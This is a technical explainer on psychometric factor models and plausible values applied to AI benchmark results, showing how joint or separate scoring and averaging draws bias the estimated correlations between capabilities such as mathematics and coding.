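# Plausible values, factor scores and the correlations among AI capabilities

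## Latent capabilities, factor scores and the correlations in question

Psychometrics uses test results to measure abilities that can't be observed directly, such as reading comprehension or spatial reasoning. A *factor score* is an estimate of one test-taker's level of such an ability. A *plausible value* is a random draw from the range of levels consistent with the test-taker's results. Plausible values are common in educational surveys. *What can we learn from Plausible Values?* (Marsman, Maris and colleagues, 2016) explains that these surveys aim to estimate the distribution of an ability across a population.

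AI developers now run their systems on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way, and the same tools apply. Systems that do well in mathematics tend to do well in coding too. This raises the questions of how closely the underlying abilities are related and whether a system's coding ability could be predicted from its mathematical ability. Anyone who answers by computing ability scores for each system and correlating them needs to know whether the correlations among the scores match those among the abilities.

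Single plausible values preserve the correlations among abilities if the analyst draws the values for all abilities jointly and from a correct model, but averages of many draws do not. A transformation can restore the correlations in the averages, but only as accurately as the model has estimated them. Nobody appears to have published a test of averaged plausible values on AI benchmark data, so these conclusions about AI systems rest on algebra, psychometric simulations and factor studies of AI systems.

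### From a table of results to capabilities

The analysis starts from a table of results, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls the response matrix. Each row is a system, each column is a question or task, and each cell holds the result. For agents, which act over many steps, a row is a model together with its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and handles its errors), so part of what looks like the model's ability may come from the scaffold. These tables tend to have few rows. In the lab's collection, the table for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro has 12,257 questions but only 48 systems.

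Averaging over the questions in each benchmark gives a smaller table of systems by benchmarks. A set of benchmarks run on a common set of systems is an *evaluation suite*. People rarely care about the particular questions in it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that going from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability" means inferring a hidden property of the system from a count. That inference needs a model.

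The usual one is the common factor model. It treats a system's benchmark scores as mixtures of a few unobserved abilities, plus whatever is peculiar to each benchmark:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the vector of one system's scores on p benchmarks, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across systems. ξ (xi) is the vector of the system's q *latent capabilities*, or factors, which also have mean 0 and variance 1. Λ (lambda) is a p × q matrix of *loadings*, which measure how strongly each benchmark's score depends on each capability. The remainder, ε, is error.

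Φ (phi) is the matrix of *inter-factor correlations*, meaning the correlations among the capabilities across a population of AI systems; a different choice of systems can give a different Φ. Θ (theta) is a diagonal matrix of the error variances. If errors are independent of capabilities and of one another, the correlations among the benchmarks must be

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ

where the prime marks a transposed matrix. Analysts work backwards from this. They observe Σ, approximately, and look for values of Λ, Φ and Θ that reproduce it. Andersson and Yang-Wallentin (2020), in *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression*, use this notation and assume that capabilities and errors follow normal distributions. The formulas below need that assumption as well.

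A small example will serve throughout. An evaluation suite has four mathematics benchmarks and four coding benchmarks. Every benchmark has a loading of √0.5, about 0.71, on its own capability and zero on the other, so half the variance of each score comes from the capability and half from error. The two capabilities correlate 0.6. It follows that two mathematics benchmarks correlate 0.5 with each other, and that a mathematics benchmark correlates only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with a coding benchmark. Someone who took that 0.3 for the relation between the two abilities would be out by half. (Andersson and Yang-Wallentin simulated the same layout, two factors with four indicators each, at correlations from −0.8 to 0.8.)

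The correlation of 0.6 between mathematics and coding in this example depends on the assumption, expressed in the zero loadings, that coding benchmarks measure no mathematics and mathematics benchmarks measure no coding. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, describe the rotation problem that arises without such constraints. One can replace a pair of factors with linear combinations of the two, adjust the loadings and correlations to match, and fit the data exactly as well, so the correlation has no definite value if the pattern of loadings is left free.

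A straight-line model is a poor fit for single questions marked right or wrong, because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory avoids this problem. The review *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes its models as latent factor models, typically for categorical responses. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is an S-shaped logistic function of the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* also covers a two-parameter version, which gives each question a discrimination that works much like a loading, and a three-parameter version, which adds a floor for lucky guesses. These models assume that answers to different questions are independent given the ability, an assumption that can fail when questions share a reading passage.

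### Why the data never fix a capability

Even if an analyst knows Λ, Φ and Θ exactly, a system's capabilities cannot be determined exactly from its scores. In the example, each system has eight benchmark scores but ten unknowns (two capabilities and eight errors). Beauducel, Harms and Hilger (2016), in *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors*, give this surplus of unknowns as the reason nobody can compute factors exactly. Each additional benchmark adds another error, so the surplus never goes away, but it matters less in practice as good benchmarks accumulate.

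Psychometricians call this *factor score indeterminacy*. Andersson and Yang-Wallentin write the capabilities as a sum of two parts:

ξ = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x + Bg

The benchmark results determine the first part. In the second, g is a set of random variables unrelated to the results, and B scales them to the right size. Two researchers would agree on the first part, as Oklahoma State University's *What is a factor score?* explains, but could fill in the second very differently and both satisfy the model. If one adds Bg and the other subtracts it, their values for the same capability, mathematics, correlate at only 0.63 in the example. Some methods use further assumptions to try to eliminate this difference. One, described in *Identification of Factor Scores by Regression with External Variables*, assumes that individuals fall into a few clusters with similar scores.

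Φ does not have this problem. Andersson and Yang-Wallentin note that indeterminacy does not directly affect the estimation of parameters inside the measurement model. An analyst can therefore know quite precisely that two capabilities correlate at 0.6 without being able to determine either capability precisely for a single system. The problem arises when someone computes the scores first and then correlates them.

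Bayesian statistics treats the open part as ordinary uncertainty. Before any testing, a system's capabilities follow the population distribution, with correlations Φ. The benchmark results narrow this down to a *posterior*, the distribution of the system's possible capability values given its results and the model. In the normal model the posterior is normal too, with

mean = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x

covariance V = (Φ⁻¹ + Λ′Θ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹

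The data determine the posterior mean, which is called the *regression score*. *Coefficients of factor score determinacy for mean plausible values* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2021) traces this score to Thurstone in 1935. A plausible value is one random draw from the whole posterior.

V is easier to read from the inside out. Φ⁻¹ is the information that comes from the population, and Λ′Θ⁻¹Λ is the information that the benchmarks add. The results x appear nowhere in it, so every system tested on the same benchmarks has the same V, whether it did brilliantly or badly. (In item response models precision does vary with ability.)

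In the example, *separate scoring* fits a separate model for each capability. The population contributes 1 unit of information and each of the four benchmarks contributes 0.5/0.5 = 1 more, so the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. *Joint scoring* puts both capabilities in one model with their correlation. The posterior variance of each drops to 0.185, because coding results also provide information about mathematics, and the two capabilities have a posterior covariance of 0.031.

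Suppose a system is one standard deviation above average on all four mathematics benchmarks and exactly average on all four coding benchmarks. Scoring the two capabilities separately gives it 1.13 in mathematics and 0 in coding, while scoring them jointly gives it 1.05 and 0.18. Joint scoring moves each score towards the other because a system in this population that is strong in one capability is usually strong in the other.

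### Determinacy and reliability

*Determinacy* is the correlation between a factor score and the factor it stands for. For the regression score of capability k it is

ρₖ = √[ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ]ₖₖ = √(1 − Vₖₖ)

where the subscript kk picks out the k-th diagonal entry. No other linear combination of the benchmarks correlates more highly with the capability. The formula contains only model parameters, as Beauducel and Hilger stress, so an analyst can work it out without ever seeing the true values.

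*Reliability* is the share of a score's variance that comes from the capability and not from error. For one capability and p benchmarks with the same loading λ,

reliability = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²)

Beauducel, Harms and Hilger derive this expression by correlating the total score on one set of tests with the total on a hypothetical, equivalent set. Beauducel and Hilger (2023) derive the same expression as the square of the determinacy in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* Four benchmarks with λ² = 0.5 give 2/2.5 = 0.8, so each capability scored separately in the example has reliability 0.8 and determinacy 0.89. A reliability of 0.9 would require nine such benchmarks, or four with loadings of about 0.83.

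Under joint scoring, the two routes give slightly different values. The squared determinacy is 0.815, whereas the correlation with an equivalent second suite would be 0.827. The correlation is higher because the coding benchmarks' contribution to the mathematics score would recur in the second suite, even though not all of that contribution reflects mathematical ability.

These are ordinary values for tests of people. In a 2026 study of a questionnaire on concern for future generations, *Psychometric validation of the Loyola Generativity Scale in Chilean teachers*, determinacies ranged from 0.892 to 0.929. Their squares matched the reported reliabilities to within 0.001.

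The error term ε in this model includes more than chance. Beauducel, Harms and Hilger follow the psychometrician Lee Cronbach in treating the specific content of a test item as error, and the specific content of a whole AI benchmark counts as error in the same way. A developer can run a benchmark fifty times to average away the randomness in a system's answers, but any skill that this benchmark requires and the others do not will stay in ε.

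Small samples can also inflate estimates of determinacy. Beauducel and Hilger's 2021 simulations compared the determinacy formula with the true correlation between scores and factors. With three uncorrelated factors, six tests per factor, loadings of 0.4 and 200 cases, the formula gave 0.75 on average when the true correlation was 0.71. With loadings of 0.8, the gap almost vanished. Many evaluation suites have fewer than 200 systems, so determinacies for AI capabilities are probably overestimated unless the loadings are high. Beauducel and Hilger recommend reporting a bias-corrected figure alongside the uncorrected one.

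### What "preserving the correlations" is for

People want scores to preserve correlations for different reasons, and a score that suits one of them can fail another.

A laboratory might publish *capability profiles*, each system's set of scores on several latent capabilities, for others to analyse. Readers will correlate the mathematics column with the coding column and expect to find 0.6, so they need scores whose correlations reproduce Φ. *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2019) lists this property, called correlational accuracy, as one of the usual criteria for factor scores. The others are a high correlation with the right factor and no correlation with the wrong ones.

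A researcher might instead want the slope from regressing one capability on another, such as how much coding ability rises, on average, for each unit of mathematics. With two standardised capabilities, the slope equals the correlation, 0.6. The distinction matters when there are several predictors, because each slope then depends on all the correlations, or when the scores have unequal variances. Beauducel and Hilger (2022), in *Correlation-preserving mean plausible values as a basis for prediction*, show that averaged plausible values reproduce neither the model's inter-factor correlations nor its slopes. But reproducing Φ does not guarantee better slopes. When Andersson and Yang-Wallentin used factor scores to predict an *observed* outcome, the regression score, which does not reproduce Φ, generally estimated the slopes better than a score built to reproduce Φ exactly.

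A developer who has run a new model on the mathematics benchmarks but not the coding ones may want to estimate its coding ability. Gaps like this are common. The table for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems and is 88.8% full, since older models were tested only on the earlier problems. The gaps are not random, because newer models tend to be more capable. The developer can use the population correlation to make the estimate, but also needs to know how large the error could be for this particular model. At a correlation of 0.6, it could be large. Even perfect knowledge of a model's mathematics ability would explain 36% of the variance in coding ability, leaving a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 1 if the developer knew nothing about the model.

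## How plausible values are drawn and what a single draw preserves

Plausible values come from educational surveys and suit the aim of these surveys, which is to report how well groups do, such as eighth-graders in the United States. No pupil receives a score. A developer who wants to know how well a new model codes instead needs the best estimate for that one model.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests pupils across the US, was the first to use plausible values. Its eighth-grade mathematics assessment has about 150 questions, and Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez (2024), in *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*, estimate that a pupil would need about five hours to answer them all. Pupils get about one hour, so each answers only a sample. These answers are enough to describe a large group, but they leave any one pupil's ability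 very uncertain.

Wu (2004), in *Plausible Values*, traces the method to the analysis of the 1983–84 NAEP data, in which Robert Mislevy and colleagues built on Donald Rubin's work on multiple imputation. Multiple imputation fills in missing data several times with different random guesses, so that the spread among the results reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. Mislevy and colleagues treated ability as data that are missing for everyone. Two international surveys of pupils, TIMSS and PISA, later adopted the method.

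AI evaluations instead have many questions and few test-takers, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out. The tests are rarely too short, but capabilities stay uncertain because the skills specific to each benchmark count as error. If all the error in the running example comes from such skills, the posterior variance would stay at 0.185 even if every benchmark had a million questions.

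AI researchers have mostly used a single estimate per model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses the posterior mode, the peak of the posterior. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) comes closer to plausible values by fitting a Gaussian posterior on top of a neural version of item response theory, but it uses that posterior to identify which benchmark questions are informative.

### The drawing algorithm

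For an evaluation suite the procedure would run as follows.

1. Fit the factor model to the table of benchmark results. This gives estimates of Λ, Φ and Θ, together with their uncertainty.
2. Draw one set of values for Λ, Φ and Θ from their posterior.
3. Use these values to compute each system's posterior mean, ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x, and the posterior covariance V.
4. For each system, draw all the capabilities together from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
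5. Go back to step 2, and repeat until there are M sets of draws.

The output is M complete tables, each with one row per system and one column per capability.

The word "together" in step 4 matters. Take the earlier system with posterior means of 1.05 in mathematics and 0.18 in coding, where the posterior variances are 0.185 and the posterior covariance is 0.031. To draw both capabilities at once, the computer generates two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and sets

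mathematics = 1.05 + 0.43z₁

coding = 0.18 + 0.07z₁ + 0.42z₂

The term 0.07z₁ produces the posterior covariance. If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, the draw is 1.48 for mathematics and 0.04 for coding. If the next pair is −0.8 and 1.2, the draw is 0.70 and 0.63, which makes the same system look almost as good at coding as at mathematics. Wu warns against giving pupils plausible values as scores because this randomness would give two pupils with identical answers different results.

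*Assessing fit of latent regression models*, by Sinharay, Guo and colleagues, describes how NAEP carries out these steps. The population part of NAEP's model regresses up to five abilities on pupils' background characteristics. NAEP draws the regression coefficients at random, computes each pupil's posterior mean and covariance, and then draws all the abilities jointly. But it holds the question parameters and the residual covariance fixed at their estimates. The residual covariance is the covariance among abilities that background does not explain. Fixing these values matters little with many thousands of pupils. It would matter more with 50 AI systems, because holding the covariance fixed treats the correlations as known.

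Software also differs on this point. Jorgensen, in *Plausible-Values Imputation of Factor Scores Estimated from a lavaan Model*, documents a function in semTools, a package for the statistical language R. For an ordinary fitted model, the function draws jointly from a normal distribution around each case's factor scores and keeps the fitted parameters fixed, so it skips step 2. It also does not accept categorical data, which rules out questions marked right or wrong. For a model fitted by Bayesian methods, it instead uses saved samples from the posterior, so the parameters vary from one set of plausible values to the next. Mplus, a commercial program for latent variable models, also takes its plausible values from Bayesian estimation. Two analysts who both report "twenty plausible values" may therefore have allowed for different amounts of uncertainty.

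### Pooling the sets

To estimate the correlation between mathematics and coding, the analyst should compute it in each of the M tables as if the draws were the true capabilities, then average the M results. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy label it wrong to average each pupil's draws before computing the correlation, and they show the resulting bias in simulated surveys.

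The standard error needs two ingredients. Let U be the ordinary sampling variance of the statistic, averaged over the M tables, and let B be the variance of the M answers around their mean. Rubin's rule for the total variance, which NCES, the US government's education statistics centre, sets out for users of NAEP, is

T = U + (1 + 1/M)B

U measures the uncertainty from having only some of the test-takers in the population, and B measures the uncertainty from not observing their abilities. The extra B/M is added because M, the number of sets of plausible values, is finite. NAEP uses twenty sets, so this term is 5% of B.

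In the example with 50 systems, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.09 if the capabilities were visible. Pooled draws with the parameters held fixed give about 0.11. If the analyst draws the parameters as well, the figure is about 0.13, so skipping step 2 would leave out a good part of the uncertainty. (Few systems also make the estimate of Φ itself shaky.)

### Why one joint draw keeps the correlations

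Pooling reduces noise, but each table already has the right correlations on average. The proof is short. Let m be a system's posterior mean. A plausible value is m plus random noise e, which has covariance V and is independent of the benchmark results:

ξ* = m + e

The posterior mean is m = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x, and x has covariance Σ. Across systems, therefore, the posterior means have covariance

Cov(m) = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ΛΦ = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ

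For normal variables, the posterior covariance is the population covariance minus the part that the data explain, so V = Φ − ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ. (A matrix identity makes this equal to the earlier formula for V.) Hence Cov(m) = Φ − V. The noise adds V back:

Cov(ξ*) = (Φ − V) + V = Φ

In the example, the posterior means have variance 0.815 and covariance 0.569. The noise adds variance 0.185 and covariance 0.031, bringing the totals to 1 and 0.6. The draws therefore correlate at 0.6, as the capabilities do.

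The result does not depend on normality. Marsman and colleagues give a more general argument that also applies to item response models. We can describe a test-taker by drawing an ability from the population and then test results given that ability, or by drawing the results first and then the ability from its posterior given those results. A plausible value is a second draw from the same posterior, so the plausible value and the results have the same joint distribution as the true ability and the results. A single draw therefore also preserves slopes, percentiles, and correlations between a capability and a benchmark.

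All this requires the correct posterior, which depends on having the right pattern of loadings, error variances and Φ, and on the population of systems being approximately normal. Fitting the model already gives an estimate of Φ, and drawing plausible values adds no information about it. *Estimating Population Characteristics*, a tutorial on survey methods, notes that one could stop once the population model is estimated. Surveys still draw plausible values because other researchers want a table that ordinary statistical software can read.

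In a small simulation by Wu, the variance of the plausible values closely matched the true variance of a single ability. The simulation had 300 pupils, 20 questions and a true ability variance of 1, and Wu repeated it ten times. Each of five sets of plausible values had an average variance between 0.99 and 1.01. Maximum likelihood estimates, which use a pupil's answers without any population model, had a variance of 1.45.

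Drawing one value per system reproduces the population distribution, but each draw estimates its system's ability less accurately than the posterior mean does. In the example, a system's drawn mathematics value correlates 0.815 with its true mathematics ability, while the posterior mean correlates 0.90. The draw's average squared error is twice as large, 0.37 against 0.185, because the draw adds noise with the same variance as the posterior.

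The columns must also come from the same set. Taking mathematics from the first table and coding from the second loses the covariance in the noise and gives a correlation of 0.569. The loss is small here, but it grows with the posterior covariance, which is larger when, for example, many benchmarks load on both capabilities.

### Draws from separate models

A laboratory might instead fit one model to the mathematics benchmarks and another to the coding benchmarks, and draw plausible values from each. This is natural, since much published work estimates one ability at a time.

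In the separate mathematics model, the posterior mean is 0.8 times the sum of the true ability and an error, where 0.8 is the reliability. The coding model has the same form. Errors on mathematics benchmarks are independent of errors on coding benchmarks, so the covariance between the two posterior means is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384

The noise in the two draws is now also independent, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it raises each variance from 0.8 to 1. The single draws therefore correlate at 0.384 instead of 0.6.

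Each column of separately drawn values has the correct mean and variance, but the correlation between columns is too low. It is even lower than the correlation without plausible values, which is 0.48 between the plain average of the four mathematics benchmarks and that of the four coding benchmarks. Using plain averages multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, while using separate draws multiplies it by the product itself, because the draws add more noise to scores that were already noisy.

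The difference is large when reliability is low. If both capabilities had a reliability of 0.5, separate draws would give a correlation of 0.15, while plain averages would give 0.30. Drawing more sets does not help, because every set has the same bias and pooling does not remove it.

NAEP avoids this by drawing a pupil's values on all the scales within a subject together. NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* explains that each of the twenty draws comes from the pupil's joint posterior distribution over those scales. Doing the same for AI systems would mean putting the mathematics and coding benchmarks into one statistical model, even if the laboratory is interested only in mathematics.

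### How far more testing corrects a wrong model

Using a separate model for each capability amounts to assuming that the two are uncorrelated. The true correlation was 0.6 and the draws correlated at 0.384, so the benchmark results moved the correlation more than halfway from the assumed value of zero to the true value. If the analyst had drawn the two capabilities jointly with the correlation fixed at 0.3, which is closer to the truth, the draws would have correlated at about 0.48.

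Let f be the true distribution of an ability and g the distribution that the analyst assumes. Marsman and colleagues proved in general that, unless g is correct, the distribution of plausible values across all test-takers is closer to f than g is, and that it approaches f as the number of questions goes to infinity. Some critics had supposed that plausible values can only return g, and so reveal nothing the analyst had not put in, but this holds only if g is correct.

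The proof uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By this measure, the gap between f and the distribution of the draws is at most an average of the gaps between the correct posteriors and the assumed ones. With no questions, that average equals the gap between f and g, and adding a question never increases it. The average falls to zero if each test-taker's posterior narrows to a single point as questions are added. The theorem assumes that the item response model is correct and that g does not rule out any ability level that occurs in the population.

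In one of their simulations, the abilities of 10,000 people formed two overlapping humps, one for boys and one for girls. The analyst assumed a single normal distribution, but with 40 questions the draws still began to show the true shape.

The theorem does not guarantee how close the distribution of the draws is to the true distribution after a given number of questions. Marsman and colleagues estimated this using the answers of 1,738 Canadian pupils to reading questions from the 2006 PISA survey. The true distribution is unknown, so they compared each result with their best estimate, which used all 26 questions and a detailed model of pupils' backgrounds. The table shows the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

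| Questions per pupil | Standard normal assumed | Normal, with mean and variance estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| 14 | 0.088 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.133 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.065 |

Estimating two numbers from the data helped far more than going from 14 questions to 26. But a more elaborate population model, with 52 parameters, did worse than the simple normal distribution when there were two questions per pupil. Its gap was 0.109, because there was too little data to estimate so many parameters. A suite with a few dozen AI systems could run into the same problem much sooner.

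The factor model of AI capabilities treats each benchmark as one measurement, so adding new benchmarks narrows the posterior much more than adding questions to existing ones. With separate factor models, the draws would correlate at 0.53 if each capability had 16 benchmarks and at 0.57 if each had 40.

### Variables left out of the conditioning model

People who receive plausible values usually want to relate them to another variable. In education this might be family income. In AI it might be training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or success at a task outside the suite. Whether the draws relate correctly to that variable depends on the *conditioning model*, the variables and relations the analyst assumed when drawing them.

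Call the outside variable y. The noise e in a draw comes from a random number generator, so it has no relation to anything that was left out of the conditioning model. It follows that

Cov(ξ*, y) = Cov(m, y)

The draw gets only as much of the relation as the posterior mean already had. If y is unrelated to the benchmark errors, the posterior means in the example have the following relations to it:

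Cov(m₁, y) = 0.74c₁ + 0.12c₂

Cov(m₂, y) = 0.12c₁ + 0.74c₂

Here y has variance 1, and c₁ and c₂ are its true correlations with mathematics and coding. Suppose the logarithm of training compute correlates 0.7 with both capabilities. Its correlation with the draws for each capability would be about 0.61. With separate models it would be 0.56.

The error can also be an overestimate. Suppose success at an outside task correlates 0.7 with mathematics and 0.2 with coding. The joint draws would show 0.54 and 0.24. The first is too low and the second slightly too high, because the model used mathematics results to help estimate coding without any information that this task depends on mathematics in particular. The correlation between the two capabilities is still 0.6 in the same table, so draws can reproduce Φ correctly and still give wrong correlations with variables outside the model.

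Separate scoring is a case of the same mistake. The model that produces the mathematics draws omits coding, and the model that produces the coding draws omits mathematics. Each omission multiplies the correlation by 0.8.

Surveys deal with this by conditioning on almost everything they know about a pupil. NAEP reduces its background variables to a smaller number of principal components, which are weighted combinations that retain most of the variation, and conditions on those. For a German education study, Scharl, Carstensen and Gnambs (2020) state in *Estimating Plausible Values with NEPS Data* that the background model must contain every variable relevant to the research question. NCES's *Potential Bias in Analysis Results Using Variables Not Included in the Model* puts the potential bias for omitted variables in the 1988 reading data below 5% in simple regressions and below 10% in multiple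 regressions. Those figures are low partly because the included variables acted as proxies for the omitted ones. A conditioning model that contains only benchmark scores has no such proxies, and in the compute example the shortfall was about 14%.

Schofield, Junker and colleagues (2014) found in *Predictive Inference Using Latent Variables with Covariates* that a large conditioning model does not always prevent bias. It does when ability is the outcome, so if a researcher asks how coding ability varies with training compute, the draws give an unbiased answer as long as the conditioning model included compute.

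When ability is a predictor, as when a researcher asks how success at an outside task depends on coding ability and compute, the conditioning model must also include the outcome, task success. Without it, the draws are too weakly related to the outcome, as in the examples above. But once the conditioning model specifies how ability depends on the outcome and the other variables, Bayes' rule determines how the outcome depends on ability. If a later researcher fits an equation of a different form, it contradicts the model that produced the draws, and the estimates can be biased.

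The two forms agree if every variable is normally distributed and every relation is linear, but they can easily disagree in practice. For example, a laboratory might include task success as a linear term, and a reader might then model it as a pass-or-fail outcome, with the probability of passing rising steeply past some level of coding ability.

Schofield and colleagues tested how much this matters using wage data from the 1992 US National Adult Literacy Survey. Their sample was 4,950 men who worked full time, each of whom had answered only a fraction of the survey's literacy questions. Before adjustment for literacy, the gap in log wages between black and white men was 0.368. Adjusting with the survey's own plausible values, which had wages in their conditioning model, reduced the gap to 0.140, so literacy accounted for 62% of it. When Schofield and colleagues instead estimated literacy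 and the wage equation together in a single model, the gap fell to 0.083, and literacy accounted for 77% of the original gap.

The true figure is unknown, so the comparison shows how much the methods disagree but not how wrong either is. The estimated effect of literacy hardly changed between them (0.247 and 0.256), but the coefficient on another variable, which the survey had recorded directly, changed a lot. Likewise, a researcher studying AI systems could get a reasonable slope for coding ability and a poor one for compute in the same regression.

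Schofield and colleagues recommend the single model for such questions. It has three parts: how ability produces test results, how ability varies with the background variables, and how the outcome depends on ability and background. The researcher estimates the three parts together, which requires the original test results but not anyone else's draws. For outside researchers to fit such a model, a laboratory would have to publish the benchmark scores behind its capability profiles, not only plausible values.

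Problems can also arise when test-takers are related, as with pupils in the same school or AI systems that share a base model or training data. *Plausible Values and Multilevel Models in Large-Scale Assessments* (2025) examined draws that ignored such grouping. The estimated regression effects were still consistent (they approach the true values as the sample grows), but in simulations the standard errors and confidence intervals were invalid. By analogy, draws that ignore model families could give about the right slope on compute but an unreliable margin of error.

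## What averaging the draws does to the correlations

Twenty tables of plausible values give an analyst twenty different numbers for each system's mathematics ability. Most readers want one number, so the analyst may average the twenty. In 2010, Asparouhov and Muthén proposed using averages of many draws as scores for individuals, as Beauducel and Hilger recount. Averaging removes the random noise from each system's score, but the columns need that noise to have the correct variances and correlations.

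### From one draw to many

All M draws for a system share its posterior mean m, and their noise, which has covariance V, is independent from one draw to the next. Averaging therefore leaves m alone and divides the covariance of the noise by M. Across systems the posterior means have covariance Φ − V, as in the proof for a single draw, so

Cov(average of M draws) = (Φ − V) + V/M = Φ − (1 − 1/M)V

With one draw, the V term vanishes and the covariance is Φ. As M grows, the covariance tends to Φ − V, the covariance of the regression scores. For two capabilities with true correlation φ, the correlation between the averages then tends to

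(φ − V₁₂) / √[(1 − V₁₁)(1 − V₂₂)]

This generally differs from φ, as Beauducel and Hilger point out.

In the running example, V₁₁ and V₂₂ are 0.185 and V₁₂ is 0.031. Averaging five draws gives each score a variance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.185 = 0.852 and the pair a covariance of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.031 = 0.575. The correlation is 0.575/0.852 = 0.675. The table gives the results for other numbers of draws, along with the correlation under separate scoring.

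| Draws averaged | Variance of each score (joint) | Correlation between scores (joint) | Correlation between scores (separate) | Correlation with true ability (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.384 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.675 | 0.457 | 0.883 |
| 20 | 0.824 | 0.692 | 0.474 | 0.898 |
| Limit | 0.815 | 0.698 | 0.480 | 0.903 |

Averaging just five draws moves the joint correlation about three quarters of the way from 0.600 to its limit, so an analyst can't avoid the problem by averaging only a few.

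The formula treats the model's parameters as known, whereas Bayesian software also varies them from draw to draw. Beauducel and Hilger tested whether the averages still approach the regression scores in the same simulations that checked the determinacy formula. They simulated 1,000 samples under each of 16 conditions, which combined three or five factors, loadings of 0.4 or 0.8, factor correlations of 0 or 0.4, and 200 or 800 cases. For each case they averaged 1,000 draws. In all 16 conditions, the mean correlation across samples between these averages and the regression scores was above 0.99. The two kinds of score were also almost equally accurate, as their correlations with the true factors never differed by more than 0.002.

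That simulation supports the limit, but it did not correlate the scores for different factors, so it does not measure the inflation. In the 2022 journal version, Beauducel and Hilger added that correlating single draws within each set, then averaging those correlations over the sets, gives an adequate estimate of the correlations between factors. This agrees with the algebra. The smallest samples had 200 cases, so with 50 AI systems the averaged draws might follow the regression scores less closely.

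### Why joint scoring inflates the correlation

Averaging away all the noise removes 18.5% of each score's variance but only about 5% of the covariance between the two scores. The correlation rises because it measures covariance relative to variance.

The covariance holds up because joint scoring uses every benchmark twice. Let A be a system's average result on the four mathematics benchmarks and B its average on the four coding benchmarks. The posterior means are

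mathematics = 1.05A + 0.18B

coding = 0.18A + 1.05B

A and B correlate at only 0.48, but both scores are calculated from both A and B. Of the scores' covariance of 0.569, 0.338 comes from the covariance between A and B, and the remaining 0.231 comes from each of them appearing in both formulas. As a result, if a system does well on the mathematics benchmarks for reasons specific to those benchmarks, its coding score also goes up.

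Psychometricians call this "borrowing strength". *Augmented Scores* (Wainer, Vevea and colleagues, 2001) applies the phrase to computing scores from small numbers of test items. How much the model borrows depends on Φ. If mathematics and coding were uncorrelated, the weight would be zero instead of 0.18, and the averages would be uncorrelated too. If they correlated at −0.6, the averages would correlate at −0.698.

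Benchmarks that measure both capabilities make the inflation worse. Suppose each mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.6 on mathematics and 0.2 on coding, and each coding benchmark the reverse. A good result could then come from either capability, which makes the two harder to separate. The averages correlate at 0.82 in the limit, although the true correlation is still 0.6 and the model is correct. Many real coding benchmarks require some mathematics, so this example may be more realistic than one in which each benchmark measures a single capability.

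Separate scoring produces the opposite error. Averaging the draws raises the correlation from 0.384 to 0.48, which is closer to the true value but still too low. With equal loadings, the posterior mean in a one-capability model is the plain average of the benchmarks on a different scale, so averaging many draws gives nearly the same correlation as plain averages. *To Score or Not to Score?* (Bhaktha and Lechner, 2021) describes the corresponding problem in regressions, where measurement error in a skill score tends to shrink the skill's coefficient and inflate those of the other predictors.

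The true value of 0.6 therefore lies between the two averaged results, 0.48 and 0.698. Someone who downloads a table of averaged scores can't tell if its correlations are too high or too low without knowing whether the laboratory scored the capabilities jointly.

More benchmarks reduce both errors. The joint averages would correlate at 0.633 in the limit with 16 benchmarks per capability, and at 0.614 with 40. Stronger loadings help too. Beauducel, Hilger and Kuhl (2023), in *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations*, calculated how much regression scores inflate the correlations between factors. They covered 672 combinations of conditions, with three to nine factors and five or ten tests loading mainly on each. The true correlations ranged from 0 to 0.6 and averaged 0.30. The correlations among the regression scores averaged 0.41 when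 the main loadings were 0.4, and 0.34 when they were 0.7.

The inflation grew with the true correlation, especially at low loadings. AI capabilities tend to correlate strongly, so their correlations tend to be inflated more. Cross-loadings made very little difference in these calculations, but they were only 0.10 in size and some were negative, so they partly cancelled. In simulated samples of 300 to 900 cases, the correlations among regression scores exceeded the model's estimates by about 0.07.

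### A capability that nobody tested

Suppose a laboratory runs a batch of new systems on the four mathematics benchmarks but on no coding benchmark, and takes the correlation of 0.6 between mathematics and coding from systems it tested earlier. The model can still produce a coding score for each new system, because mathematics results are informative about coding. That score is 0.6 times the system's posterior mean for mathematics.

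One column is then a fixed multiple of the other, so the two correlate at exactly 1. A reader would see a perfect correlation between mathematics and coding among systems that had been given no coding tasks.

Single draws avoid this. The posterior for coding has a variance of 0.712, and each draw includes noise of that size. The drawn columns correlate at 0.6, as they should if the new systems resemble the old ones. Averaging reduces the noise, which raises the correlation to 0.84 with five draws and 0.95 with twenty.

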